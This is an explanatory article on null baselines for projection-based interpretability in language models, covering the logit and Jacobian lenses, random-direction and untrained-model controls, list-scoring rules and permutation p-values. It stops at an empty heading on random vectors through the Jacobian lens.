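# Null baselines for projection-based interpretability: random directions, shuffled vocabularies and untrained models

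## What a projected concept list is, and what a null baseline tests

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. To do this, it computes with vectors, which are lists of up to several thousand unlabeled numbers. Interpretability research tries to work out what these vectors represent. Vocabulary projection, one of the methods that needs the least computation, scores every token in the model's vocabulary against a vector from inside the model and ranks the tokens by score. The top of that ranking is a concept list. If the top ten tokens all relate to spiders, it is natural to conclude that the vector represents spiders.

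How far that conclusion holds depends on what the same procedure returns when there is nothing to find. A null baseline tests this by running the procedure on an input that lacks the structure in question, such as a random vector or one from an untrained network.

### From a vector to a list of words

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. At each token position a transformer keeps one running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads that vector and adds something to it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the effect of one layer (normalisation left out) as

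$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$. Attention brings in information from other positions, and the feed-forward block works on one position at a time.

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector to a standard length and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per token. A token's score is the inner product of its row with the normalised vector. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order.

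The logit lens does this early. It takes $h_\ell$ from some intermediate layer, skips all the layers that remain, and applies the final step directly:

$$\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

In the blog post *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) tried this on GPT-2 and found that the middle layers already gave sensible guesses, such as "enormous" and "massive" after the words "GPT-3, an". The very early layers often gave nonsense such as "Garland".

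Vocabulary projection assumes that a model's layers share the same coordinates, and they might not. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a network could perform the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors at every layer. The information would still be there, but the lens would produce gibberish. Real transformers mostly avoid this because their layers add to the vector instead of replacing it, which tends to keep the coordinates the same from one layer to the next. Zhang and colleagues consider the assumption of shared coordinates the main limitation of the method.

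### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is an attempt to correct for the change of coordinates. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced it in July 2026: Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Suppose somebody nudges the residual stream slightly at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final residual stream at that position and at every later position $t'$. For small nudges the shift is proportional to the nudge, and the matrix that converts one into the other is the derivative, or Jacobian. On a single prompt this matrix mixes what the vector generally disposes the model to say with the use that this particular text happens to make of it. To isolate the general part, Gurnee and colleagues average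 over source positions, over the same and all later positions, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text that resembles pretraining data:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The readout is then

$$\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

With $J_\ell$ set to the identity matrix this is the logit lens again. (For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the paper, the default lens takes the derivative of the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noisy artefacts to the lists.)

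The rows of $W_U J_\ell$ are the J-lens vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) writes them as $v_t = J_\ell^\top u_t$, where $u_t$ is the token's row of $W_U$ with the linear part of the final normalisation folded in. Ranking tokens with the lens is then approximately the same as ranking them by the inner product of $v_t$ with $h_\ell$. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) decomposes $J_\ell$ into input directions, each paired with an output direction and a gain. A J-lens vector is a weighted sum of these input directions, and each weight is the gain times the alignment of the paired output direction with $u_t$. The averaged Jacobian therefore supplies the directions and gains, and the vocabulary enters only through the unembedding.

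There are far more tokens than dimensions. The largest GPT-2, for instance, has 50,257 tokens and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers. Weighted sums of J-lens vectors can therefore typically reproduce any vector whatever, and saying that an activation "can be written in terms of J-lens vectors" says nothing about it. Gurnee and colleagues get a meaningful statement by adding two restrictions:

$$h_\ell \approx \sum_t a_t v_t, \qquad a_t \ge 0, \quad \text{at most } k \text{ of the } a_t \text{ nonzero}$$

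Finding such a sum is called sparse decomposition. They use an algorithm called gradient pursuit and usually keep $k$ at 25 or below. The J-space at a layer is the set of all such sums. It is a very large collection of narrow cones, one for each choice of $k$ tokens, and not a subspace, despite its name. Most of the variance of a typical activation lies outside it.

The same vector can thus yield two lists, the tokens with the highest inner products and the tokens that a sparse decomposition selects. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses both on the same directions. The two lists can differ because ranking by inner product tends to return several near-synonyms, while the decomposition is less likely to pick a second token once the first has accounted for most of what they share.

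In the Anthropic paper, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a long series of animal names separated by commas and read the J-lens after the first name, "shark". The top tokens included *whale*, *fish*, *swimming*, *submarine* and *ocean*, almost none of which had appeared in the text. The list is impressive, and although the connection to *submarine* is less obvious, a reader soon finds one.

### Any vector gets a list

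Sorting GPT-2's 50,257 token scores produces a top ten for any vector, and every entry is a word or part of one because the vocabulary contains nothing else. High scores can also arise by chance. If the scores were independent draws from a normal distribution, the tenth-highest would still be about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. Because the normalisation divides out the vector's length, a faint residue produces nearly the same list as a strong signal in the same direction.

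So a readable list is not by itself evidence that the model holds the concept, and readers also bring their own expectations to it. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the Hugging Face site, runs the logit lens and the J-lens on Google's small open model Gemma 3 4B with a prompt about the animal that spins webs. The logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26 of 34, while in the J-lens "spiders" appears at layer 21 and leads the ranking from layer 22 to layer 24. The article then says that a list containing "spider" looks convincing because we already know the intended answer.

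When the listed tokens have no obvious theme, the reader has to supply more of the interpretation. *SV-Detect* (2026) describes a detector of AI-written text built on steering vectors, which are directions that push a model's behaviour one way or the other when added to the residual stream. Its logit-lens readout for the "human" end of one such direction includes *authorised*, *itially*, *£* and a run of question marks, which the paper describes as formal sentence-ending subwords and as decorative or exaggerated tokens. That description may be right, but a reader who believed this was the AI end could probably have found a description to suit that as well. *SV-Detect* does warn that readings at any single layer are noisy, and relies only on patterns that recur across several layers. This is sensible but helps less than it seems to, because each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so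 neighbouring layers will often agree on an artefact too.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) counts related tokens, which is better than relying on impressions. For steering vectors from models fine-tuned towards risky or safe behaviour, the researchers went through the top ten logit-lens tokens at layers 20 to 29 by hand and marked the ones related to risk or safety. At many layers a good share were related, including words for caution in several languages. Vectors for the paper's other tasks did not look interpretable, which shows that these readers did not find meaning everywhere. But risk is a broad topic, so the percentage needs to be compared with the share of tokens that the same readers would mark as risk-related in lists from vectors that have nothing to do with risk.

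Unreadable lists raise a similar problem. Gurnee and colleagues report that they could make no sense of the top tokens at some positions and layers, and that they do not know whether the cause is noise, concepts without a single-token name, or real content they failed to recognise. Any of these explanations may be right. But if readable lists count as evidence for the method and unreadable ones are attributed to concepts nobody has named yet, no list can count as evidence against it. A null baseline provides lists to compare with the unreadable ones.

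### Four claims that a list may seem to support

Someone who finds the shark list convincing may have concluded any of four things, and each of them needs its own evidence.

Even the most modest conclusion, that the vector differs from a random one, requires a test. Tokens with related meanings tend to have similar vectors, so a random direction near one of them will often be near the others too. The test compares the vector with random directions put through the same lens. Gurnee and colleagues use a control of this kind to estimate how many J-lens vectors are active at once. They stop counting when one more J-lens vector improves the reconstruction less than a random direction would. However, this control is based on reconstruction error, so it doesn't measure how readable a person would find a random vector's list.

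A list can pass that test and still have nothing to do with the text in front of the model, because some words turn up whatever the text is. Gurnee and colleagues found this with the template lens, a variant of their method for longer words. A small set of words reached the top on a large share of transcripts without any visible relevance, so they filtered those words out. To test whether a list belongs to its context, one can pair the lists with the wrong contexts and check whether they fit any worse. One can also change the context deliberately. When the researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, *orange* led the J-lens list at a range of layers. Across many trials of this kind, the target concept almost never appeared if the prompt had no such instruction. However, merely mentioning the concept in the prompt brought it into the lists nearly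 as often as the instruction to think about it, so the lists depended on the context mostly through the presence of a word.

An untrained model tests the claim that training produced the structure. It has the same architecture as the trained model, but all of its weights, or a stated part of them, are random. This baseline is needed because the architecture accounts for part of why projection works. The additive layers that nostalgebraist credits for the shared coordinates exist before the first training step, and GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens. A network of that design can therefore put the current token at the top of the list before it has learned anything. Comparing two trained models answers a narrower question. Gurnee and colleagues found the J-space in a base model, before the later training that turns it into an assistant, and say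 they do not know how much earlier in pretraining it emerges.

The strongest claim is that the model uses the concepts in the list. Zhang and colleagues stress that a classifier can decode information from an internal vector even when that information plays no part in the computation, and the same caution applies to lists. In the Anthropic paper, a model read a passage in Spanish, and *Spanish* appeared in the J-lens whether the task was to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, or continue the text. When the researchers swapped the *Spanish* component of the residual stream for the *French* one, the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as the author, but still continued the text in fluent Spanish. The continuation therefore did not depend on *Spanish*, even though the word was in the list during that task.

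Conversely, a vector can affect a model's behavior even when its projection is unreadable. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies function vectors, which make a model carry out a task when added to the residual stream, and finds that they can steer a model even where the logit lens does not decode the answer.

Testing whether the model uses a concept therefore means changing the vector and observing the output. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", exchanging the *spider* component for the *ant* component changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. A matched intervention, which makes a change of the same size at the same place but in a direction unrelated to the concept, tests whether the concept's direction was responsible. If it also changed the answer from 8 to 6, the result could not be attributed to the spider direction.

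| Claim | Baseline | What the baseline keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vector differs from a random one | Random directions through the same lens | The lens, the vocabulary and, if matched, the general statistics of real activations | Whatever the model computed and stored in this vector |
| The list belongs to this context | Shuffle: real lists paired with the wrong prompts or positions | Every list word for word, and how often each word occurs overall | The link between a list and the text it came from |
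| Training produced the structure | Untrained model, wholly or partly random | The architecture, the tokens, the prompts and the way of fitting the lens | Everything learned in the randomised weights |
| The model uses it | Matched intervention along an unrelated direction | The size, layer and position of the change | The alignment of the change with the listed concept |

Researchers can also shuffle the vocabulary. A label shuffle randomly reassigns the token names to the vectors, which leaves the scores unchanged but turns every list into ten arbitrary words. This baseline is easy to beat. If related tokens have similar vectors, even random directions will beat it, so a list that beats a label shuffle may still be no better than one from a random direction.

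With all of these baselines, "the same analysis" has to include the search for striking lists. Gurnee and colleagues report results at 25 layers, and the viewer they used in their research shows the top token for every layer and position of a prompt, so a forty-token prompt gives a thousand lists. Comparing the most striking of these with one list from one random vector gives the real model a thousand chances to produce a striking list and the baseline only one.

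## Choosing the score and the statistical test before reading any lists

A null baseline produces its own lists, and researchers must decide whether the real lists are better. If they read the lists before defining "better", their definition will tend to favour the real ones. It is safer to choose the null baseline, the number of lists to score and a rule for turning each list into a number before reading any of them. Human readers and language models can also supply such numbers, but their error rates must be measured separately. The scores below need only arithmetic, and they fail in predictable ways.

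### Similarity between the listed tokens

The obvious thing to measure is how alike the tokens on a list are. Every token already has a vector, its row of the unembedding matrix, so the convenient measure is the cosine between two rows: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, averages this cosine over all pairs among the top $k$ tokens and calls the result the Vocabulary Cluster Score:

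$$\text{VCS} = \binom{k}{2}^{-1} \sum_{a<b} \cos(w_a, w_b)$$

Here $w_a$ is the row of the $a$-th token on the list, and $\binom{k}{2}$ is the number of pairs. Miyashita scored lists that come from the unembedding matrix alone, without running the model. A singular value decomposition splits the matrix into perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly the rows line up with them, and each direction ranks the vocabulary. These are some of the scores for the top 20 tokens in three open models:

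| Model | What the top tokens share | VCS |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Spellings with the long s (ſ) of printing before the nineteenth century | 0.88 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Plural French adjectives | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Adverbs such as *Ironically*, *obviously*, *inevitably* | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Korean characters | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Punctuation and words such as *and* and *the* | 0.30 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Numbers | 0.28 |
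| GPT-OSS-120B | Nouns such as *Colours*, *Ages*, *Batteries* | 0.10 |

The adverbs score about a third as high as the old spellings, though most readers would more readily call the adverbs a concept. In GPT-OSS-120B, punctuation scores three times as high as the nouns. Miyashita acknowledges that a high score may reflect a shared script or grammatical function and inspects the tokens by eye to find out which, but this relies on the human judgment that the score was supposed to replace.

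The score is also circular. A token gets onto the list because its row has a large inner product with the projected vector, and rows that all point partly towards one vector also point partly towards one another. If every row on the list has cosine $c$ with that vector and the rows are otherwise unrelated, the cosine between any two of them averages $c^2$. With $c = 0.5$, tokens that share nothing except being on the list would score 0.25. The J-lens has the same problem because it ranks the same rows against $J_\ell h_\ell$.

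This effect is small for a random direction. In 1,600 dimensions, the cosines of unrelated rows with a random direction have a standard deviation of 0.025. The top 20 of 50,257 tokens would reach about 0.09, which would give them a cosine of less than 0.01 with each other. A larger problem is that real rows are related. If a component common to the whole vocabulary made up a fifth of every row's squared length, any two randomly chosen tokens would score about 0.2. Something like this may be happening in Gemma and Qwen, two of Miyashita's models. Their largest singular values are 3.8 and 5.9 times the second, compared with 1.9 times in GPT-OSS, and their mean scores (0.39 and 0.25) are also higher than that of GPT-OSS (0.14). Scoring randomly chosen tokens from each vocabulary would show how much of the difference in scores remains after accounting for this baseline.

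Miyashita defends the cosine by arguing that the model scores tokens by inner products with these same rows, so two rows at a small angle belong to tokens that the model treats as interchangeable. This is a good argument for using the cosine to judge whether a small change to the vector will affect the output unpredictably, but a poor one for using it to judge whether the list has a meaning, because the same geometry is then used both to select the tokens and to score them.

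An independent measure of word similarity avoids the circularity. Examples include how often two words occur together in a reference corpus compared with chance, and the cosine between word vectors that another program learned from other text. These resources have no entries for token fragments such as "itially". If the researcher drops fragments, a list of eight fragments and two related words gets a top score. Counting every missing pair as zero avoids that but penalises lists in languages that the resource covers badly. Either rule is acceptable if the researcher fixes it beforehand and applies it to the null lists as well. The null lists are still necessary because a random direction that happens to land near related tokens will also score well on an independent measure.

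### How far a few tokens stand out

Excess kurtosis ignores what the tokens are and describes the shape of all the scores together:

$$\text{excess kurtosis} = \frac{\text{mean of } (s-\bar{s})^4}{\left(\text{mean of } (s-\bar{s})^2\right)^2} - 3$$

Excess kurtosis is the average fourth power of the standardized scores, minus 3. It is zero for a normal distribution, and a few scores far from the average raise it sharply. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues find that the excess kurtosis of J-lens scores stays near zero through the first third of the layers, then rises, then falls again in the last few. They take the rise as one sign that the J-space starts to carry content at that depth, and conclude that there is essentially none before it. Their claim also rests on other measurements that change at about the same layer, including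 how long the same token stays at the top of the list across positions. But treating zero excess kurtosis as a sign of an empty readout assumes that random vectors also give zero, and they may not.

Suppose half the unembedding rows have length 1 and half have length 2, and that they point in many different directions. A random direction gives the short rows normally distributed scores with standard deviation 1, and the long rows normally distributed scores with standard deviation 2. The mean square of all the scores is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. The mean fourth power of a normal variable is three times the fourth power of its standard deviation, so here it is 3 × (1 + 16)/2 = 3 × 8.5. The excess kurtosis is therefore

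$$\frac{3 \times 8.5}{2.5^2} - 3 = \frac{3 \times 8.5}{6.25} - 3 = 1.08$$

with no structure present except the unequal lengths. If one row in ten has length 3 and the rest have length 1, the value is 5.33. For the J-lens the relevant lengths are those of the J-lens vectors, which differ from layer to layer, so the null value can climb with depth even if nothing else does. A researcher has to measure it at every layer, with random directions through that layer's lens.

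The early layers pose a further complication because, as Gurnee and colleagues find, the J-lens vectors there occupy a small subspace. If that subspace had only one dimension, every activation would produce the same ranking or its exact reverse, and the kurtosis would depend only on the lens. They say they cannot tell whether the early layers lack content that the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read it.

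Kurtosis is an odd score for concept lists even with the right null value. Raising ten of 50,257 normally distributed scores to six standard deviations above the mean increases the excess kurtosis by only about 0.2. Yet chance would not plausibly produce ten scores that high, and ten related words with those scores would make a very clean list. Raising a single token, such as a comma, to twenty standard deviations instead increases the excess kurtosis by about 3. Kurtosis also counts very low scores as much as very high ones, though readers don't look at the bottom of the ranking.

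### Recovery of a concept fixed in advance

If the experimenter knows what the model should be computing, they can check whether the right word is on the list instead of judging the list's coherence. Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts for this: multihop, association, multilingual, order-of-operations, poetry and typo. In each prompt the model has to compute an intermediate concept that is in neither the input nor the predicted output, such as "spider" when the prompt asks how many legs the animal that spins webs has. They chose one token position per prompt and counted the concept as recovered if its token appeared among the top $k$ at any layer. Pass@k is the fraction of concepts recovered. To get a single number, they took the area under the curve of pass@k against $\log k$, scaled so that a lens that always ranked the concept first would score 1.

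The J-lens beat the logit lens on all six sets, modestly on multihop and association and substantially on the other four. It also beat the tuned lens, which learns a separate correction for each layer by training on the model's final predictions. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on association and poetry. In those sets, the next token at the chosen position is a full stop or a line break, so a lens that mainly predicts the next token is unlikely to show the concept.

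This is the best of the three scores, because a list of impressive but wrong words scores zero. Its null value is still above zero. With GPT-2's vocabulary and a uniformly random ranking, a given token makes the top ten at one layer with probability 10/50,257. The chance that it does so at least once over 25 layers is at most 0.5%, which is negligible. For the top 1,000, the chance would be about 40% if the layers were unrelated, and somewhat less because neighbouring layers agree. All the lenses are scored over the same number of layers, so chance hits affect comparisons between lenses less than they affect any one lens's absolute score.

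A uniform ranking is also too easy to beat as a null, because some words rank high for almost any vector. Even when the prompt leaves out the concept itself, related words such as "webs" and "legs" could raise the rank of *spider* without any inference by the model. To account for both problems, the baseline needs lists from real activations as well as from random directions.

### The J-lens on GPT-2

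An independent attempt to reproduce the J-lens's advantage on GPT-2 failed, and it shows how much the choice of score matters. The experimenter, a self-described beginner, reimplemented the method for GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium (124 and 355 million parameters). With the Jacobian set to the identity, the output matched the logit lens exactly, and the computed derivatives agreed with direct perturbation of the network to within a relative error of less than one in a million. The main measure was how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next token on 60 held-out prompts.

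On GPT-2 small, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. Its median rank for the correct token was in the thousands in the early layers, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43. On GPT-2 medium, the J-lens did better at only one of 23 layers, where the two ranks were 220 and 221. Fitting the J-lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made little difference. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved its average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408, but it still did worse than the logit lens at every layer.

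Failing this test is weaker evidence against the J-lens than it seems. Gurnee and colleagues got a similar result from a similar comparison on Claude, where their lens was the worst of the three at matching the model's next-token predictions through most of the network. They consider this desirable because they want the lens to show intermediate steps. The pass@k results support that explanation, although it is also a convenient one for a bad result.

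The second measure on GPT-2 is harder to dismiss because it scored tokens up to five positions ahead, which a lens averaged over present and future effects might be expected to predict well. On GPT-2 small, the J-lens was worse by 8 to 9 nats, a factor of several thousand in probability. On GPT-2 medium, the gap was smaller but mostly grew with distance, from 5.0 to 7.3 nats. Neither measure tests for unspoken intermediate concepts, so whether the J-lens finds those in GPT-2 remains open.

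Another experimenter found the same weakness on GPT-2 medium and traced it to a few directions that the Jacobian amplifies about ten times as strongly as the residual pathway does. These directions favour grammar and punctuation over content. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to the Jacobian helped at every layer, and at layer 12 the corrected lens overtook the logit lens on a measure of agreement with the next token, scoring 0.294 against 0.275. This lead is small and comes from one layer, and some of the experiments used as few as 32 samples. Adding the identity also makes the J-lens more like the logit lens.

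The most useful finding of the failed replication is that a lens can do fairly well at next-token prediction by putting common tokens first. GPT-2's final normalisation adds a fixed vector before the unembedding, so each token gets its own fixed bonus whatever the activation. This bonus had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Subtracting it worsened the median rank at the first layer from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens. Shuffling the 50,257 tokens at random would give a median of about 25,000, so any success the J-lens had at that layer came from the bonus.

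In a further test, the experimenter kept only the largest 1% of the Jacobian's entries, and the J-lens then won on the rank measure at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, only nine different tokens reached first place, all of them generic filler such as commas and spaces. The remaining entries mostly belonged to two dimensions in which GPT-2 is known to have abnormally large activations. The lens scored well even though it gave nearly the same answer to every prompt. Counting the distinct top tokens takes a minute and would catch this problem in any projection study.

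### From a score to a p-value

Once there is a score, the test itself is simple, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) sets it out for interpretability methods in general. Run the whole analysis on the real input and on $m$ null inputs, and count the number $b$ of null runs that score at least as high as the real one. Then

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + m}$$

If the real input's score comes from the same distribution as the $m$ null scores, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $m + 1$ scores. The chance that it lands among the top $r$ is then $r/(m+1)$, or less if there are ties. If 12 of 999 random directions score at least as high as the real one, $p$ = 13/1,000 = 0.013. The real run adds 1 to both counts. Without it, a result that scored higher than all 20 null runs would get $p = 0$, which would wrongly imply that chance could never produce it.

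The formula holds for any number of null runs, but more runs allow a smaller $p$. The minimum is 0.048 with 20 runs and 0.0099 with 100. Compute is rarely an obstacle, because a random direction requires only a matrix multiplication.

The formula requires the real and null inputs to go through identical steps, including any choices the researcher makes along the way. Someone who computes token similarity, kurtosis and pass@k and reports whichever gives the lowest $p$ has three chances to get below 0.05, which raises the false-positive rate to 14% if the scores are independent. Picking one score beforehand fixes this. It also helps to report how far the real score exceeds the average null score, since with enough data even a trivial difference can produce a very small $p$.

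### Counting prompts instead of tokens

A study with 20 prompts of 100 tokens each has 2,000 lists per layer but far fewer than 2,000 independent observations, because positions in the same prompt share a text and later positions draw on earlier ones through attention. Gurnee and colleagues measured part of this dependence. They found that in the middle layers, the same token stays at the top of the J-lens list across nearby positions much more often than it does after the positions have been shuffled.

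If each prompt has 100 lists and the scores of two lists from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the standard formula for clustered data divides the number of lists by 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7. The 2,000 lists are then equivalent to about 65 independent ones, and error bars that ignore the correlation are less than a fifth as wide as they should be.

The simplest remedy is to average the scores within each prompt and treat the prompt as the unit. The test then draws one null input per prompt and counts the prompts in which the real average is higher. If the real vectors are no better than the null ones, each prompt is a coin toss, and the probability of 15 or more wins out of 20 is 0.021. Treating 1,500 wins among 2,000 positions as separate tosses would give a probability of almost zero, even though the win rate and the 20 texts are the same.

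If prompts come from a handful of templates, the researcher should count templates rather than prompts, because results can depend on the phrasing. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked models to keep track of the number of characters in a line, and checked how often a number at the top of the J-lens list was correct. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rate ranged from 14% to 56% depending on how they phrased the instruction. A thousand prompts with one phrasing would give a very precise estimate for that phrasing but little information about others.

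### The best of 2,500 lists

In the J-lens viewer, a prompt of 100 tokens read at 25 layers gives 2,500 lists. If none of them contains a real signal, an average of 25 will still pass a test at $p$ below 0.01. Dependence between lists does not change this average, but it makes the passes cluster. A direction that passes by chance may do so at six neighbouring layers, and the six passes will look like independent confirmations.

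In a 2009 neuroscience study, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. Functional MRI divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, and researchers test each one for a response. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts that an analysis of a kind common at the time found voxels in the salmon that significantly predicted the emotional situations. Each test was sound on its own, but the researchers had run a great many without correcting for the number, to show that this can produce false positives.

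The bluntest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 2,500 lists, the threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.00002, and because $p$ cannot fall below $1/(m+1)$, each list needs at least 49,999 null runs. The milder Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false positives among the lists that pass, rather than trying to prevent every one. If 100 lists pass at 0.01 when chance alone would produce 25, some of them probably reflect a real effect, but up to a quarter may be flukes, and the test cannot identify which.

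Papers usually show one list, and usually a good one, so the matching null is the best list from a null run of the same size. For each null run, the researcher scores all 2,500 lists, keeps the highest score, and compares these maxima with the real maximum in the formula for $p$. Ninety-nine runs are enough to reach 0.01, with no further correction. If null scores are normal and independent, the best of 2,500 averages about 3.5 standard deviations above the null mean. A real maximum of three standard deviations would therefore be lower than the average null maximum, even though a single null list would score that high only about once in 740 tries.

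The lists from a real prompt are not independent, however, so a null run of 2,500 unrelated random vectors has more independent chances to score high than the prompt does. Its maximum will tend to be too high, which makes the test too strict. Applying the same random rotation to all the prompt's activations avoids this, because it preserves the angles between them.

Selection also happens when researchers choose prompts, before they open the viewer. If a researcher tried twenty prompts and the paper shows the most striking one, each null run should also have twenty prompts to choose from, but few researchers record how many they tried. The practical solution is to test on new prompts. The researcher explores freely on one set, writes down which layer, position and score to use, and then runs the test once on prompts that nobody has looked at. The pass@k experiment only partly avoids selection,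 because it fixes the concept and position in advance but still takes the best result across all layers.

### What a small p-value rules out

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that AI interpretability has a deeper problem than the multiple comparisons that explain the salmon. It uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis of a system known to lack the relevant mechanism still returns an explanation. Its smallest example is BERT, an older language model, with all its weights random. When this network was given 300 film reviews, some of its internal components correlated with whether a review was positive or negative at $p < 0.05$. A correction for multiple tests should remove these correlations. A probe, meaning a simple classifier trained on the internal vectors, also predicted the sentiment with some accuracy. No such correction would remove that result, because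 random layers pass on much of the information in the words, so the vectors really do contain information about sentiment.

The paper recommends testing a result against specific explanations of how it could arise without the mechanism in question, instead of asking whether it is "better than guessing". One such explanation is that any network with the same architecture would produce the result. To test this, the researchers trained probes for sentiment on the trained BERT and on 100 randomly reinitialised copies. Every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers outperformed the random networks.

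The paper adds that with full randomisation no dead salmons (spurious findings) can remain, which is a little too strong. A test at 0.05 still lets through up to one null result in twenty, and testing several layers brings the selection problem back. BERT's base version has twelve layers, so a Bonferroni correction across them needs at least 239 random networks. The paper's results are also for probes, which are trained to predict the property being tested. A vocabulary projection has no such training, so the paper's procedure applies to concept lists but its numbers don't.

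Rejecting one alternative explanation doesn't rule out the others. The paper illustrates this with a tiny circuit in which two components each copy the input, and the output is on if either component is on. "The first component determines the output" and "the second component determines the output" both fit every ordinary run perfectly, and more data of the same kind will never separate them, but forcing one component on while the input is off will. Concept lists have the same problem. In the citrus-fruit experiment, a test against random directions can show that *orange* didn't get on the list through an accident of the vocabulary. It can't show whether the instruction or the mere mention of fruit put it there, because either would beat a random direction.

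The paper argues that better methods won't make statistics unnecessary, because many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on what a probe can learn, are statistical remedies that people introduced one method at a time. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. That exemption seems right, provided the reader can tell which lists come from exploration.

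The choice of baseline can greatly change the conclusion. In a third experiment, the researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the vectors that Pythia-160m, a small open model, computes for their names. The trained token embeddings accounted for about 45% of the variance before any layer had run. Passing them through randomised layers lowered this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. If the baseline is guessing, the whole 45% looks like geographic information computed by the layers, although it was already in the embeddings.

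## Drawing random directions that make a fair comparison

The easiest null baseline to compute for a concept list is the list that the same lens produces for a random vector. How the vector is drawn matters, because some random vectors are much easier to beat than others. A vector drawn from all possible directions shows how the vocabulary and the lens affect every list, while one that imitates the model's activations also shows the effect of what those activations have in common. If the imitation is too close, the random vector contains the concept being tested, and no real list can beat the baseline.

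### Why noise produces related words

Draw a vector $r$ whose coordinates are independent standard normal numbers, so that every direction is equally likely. A token whose row of the unembedding matrix is $w_i$ gets the score $s_i = w_i \cdot r$ (leaving out the final normalisation). Over repeated draws of $r$, the scores are normal with

$$\text{mean}(s_i) = 0, \qquad \text{var}(s_i) = |w_i|^2, \qquad \text{corr}(s_i, s_j) = \frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{|w_i|\,|w_j|} = \cos(w_i, w_j)$$

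The correlation between two tokens' scores equals the cosine between their rows, so tokens with similar rows rise and fall together even though $r$ has no meaning.

Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, all with rows of length 1. The top score will be about 4.2, and a token needs about 3.54 to make the top ten. If one token scores 4.2, the score of a second token whose row has a cosine of 0.6 with the first is normal with mean 0.6 × 4.2 = 2.52 and standard deviation $\sqrt{1 - 0.6^2}$ = 0.8. The second token makes the top ten if its score is at least (3.54 − 2.52)/0.8 = 1.28 standard deviations above this mean, which happens about 10% of the time. An arbitrary token makes the top ten with probability 10/50,000, or 0.02%, so the second token is about 500 times as likely to do so. At a cosine of 0.8 the probability is 38%, and even at 0.3 it is 0.8%, about 40 times that of an arbitrary token.

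If the top-ranked token has twenty neighbours at a cosine of 0.6 (plurals, capitalised spellings, near-synonyms), about two of them will also appear in the top ten. Three of the ten words are then related even though the vector has no content, and a reader who notices them will start looking for the theme in the other seven.

A component shared by all rows adds the same amount to every score, so it cannot affect the ranking. The calculation should therefore subtract the average row from every row first, which makes the cosine a little smaller. If the shared component makes up a fifth of every row's squared length, a raw cosine of 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.5, and the probability falls from 10% to about 5%.

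Rows also differ in length, and the standard deviation of a token's score is the length of its row. Suppose 1,000 of the 50,000 rows are 1.5 times as long as the rest. The tokens for those rows are 2% of the vocabulary, but on average they take six of the ten places on a random vector's list. If their rows are twice as long as the rest, they take nearly all ten.

Row length affects a random direction's token list more than a real concept direction's, because a random direction's cosines are all close to zero, while a concept direction has large cosines with the relevant rows. If the long rows belong to junk tokens, the null lists will be full of junk and the comparison will unfairly favor the real list. GPT-2 small may have this problem. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) rank tokens by how much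 of each row lies in the subspace that an attention head uses. They found that dividing the rows by their lengths lowered the scores of less interpretable tokens, which implies that those tokens tend to have long rows. They therefore subtract the average row and divide by length before projecting.

Equalising the rows changes the model's ranking, so the equalised ranking should not replace the ordinary one. But a researcher can score the real and null lists a second time with equalised rows. If the real list's lead over the null lists shrinks, row lengths accounted for some of that lead.

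### Random vectors through the Jacobian lens

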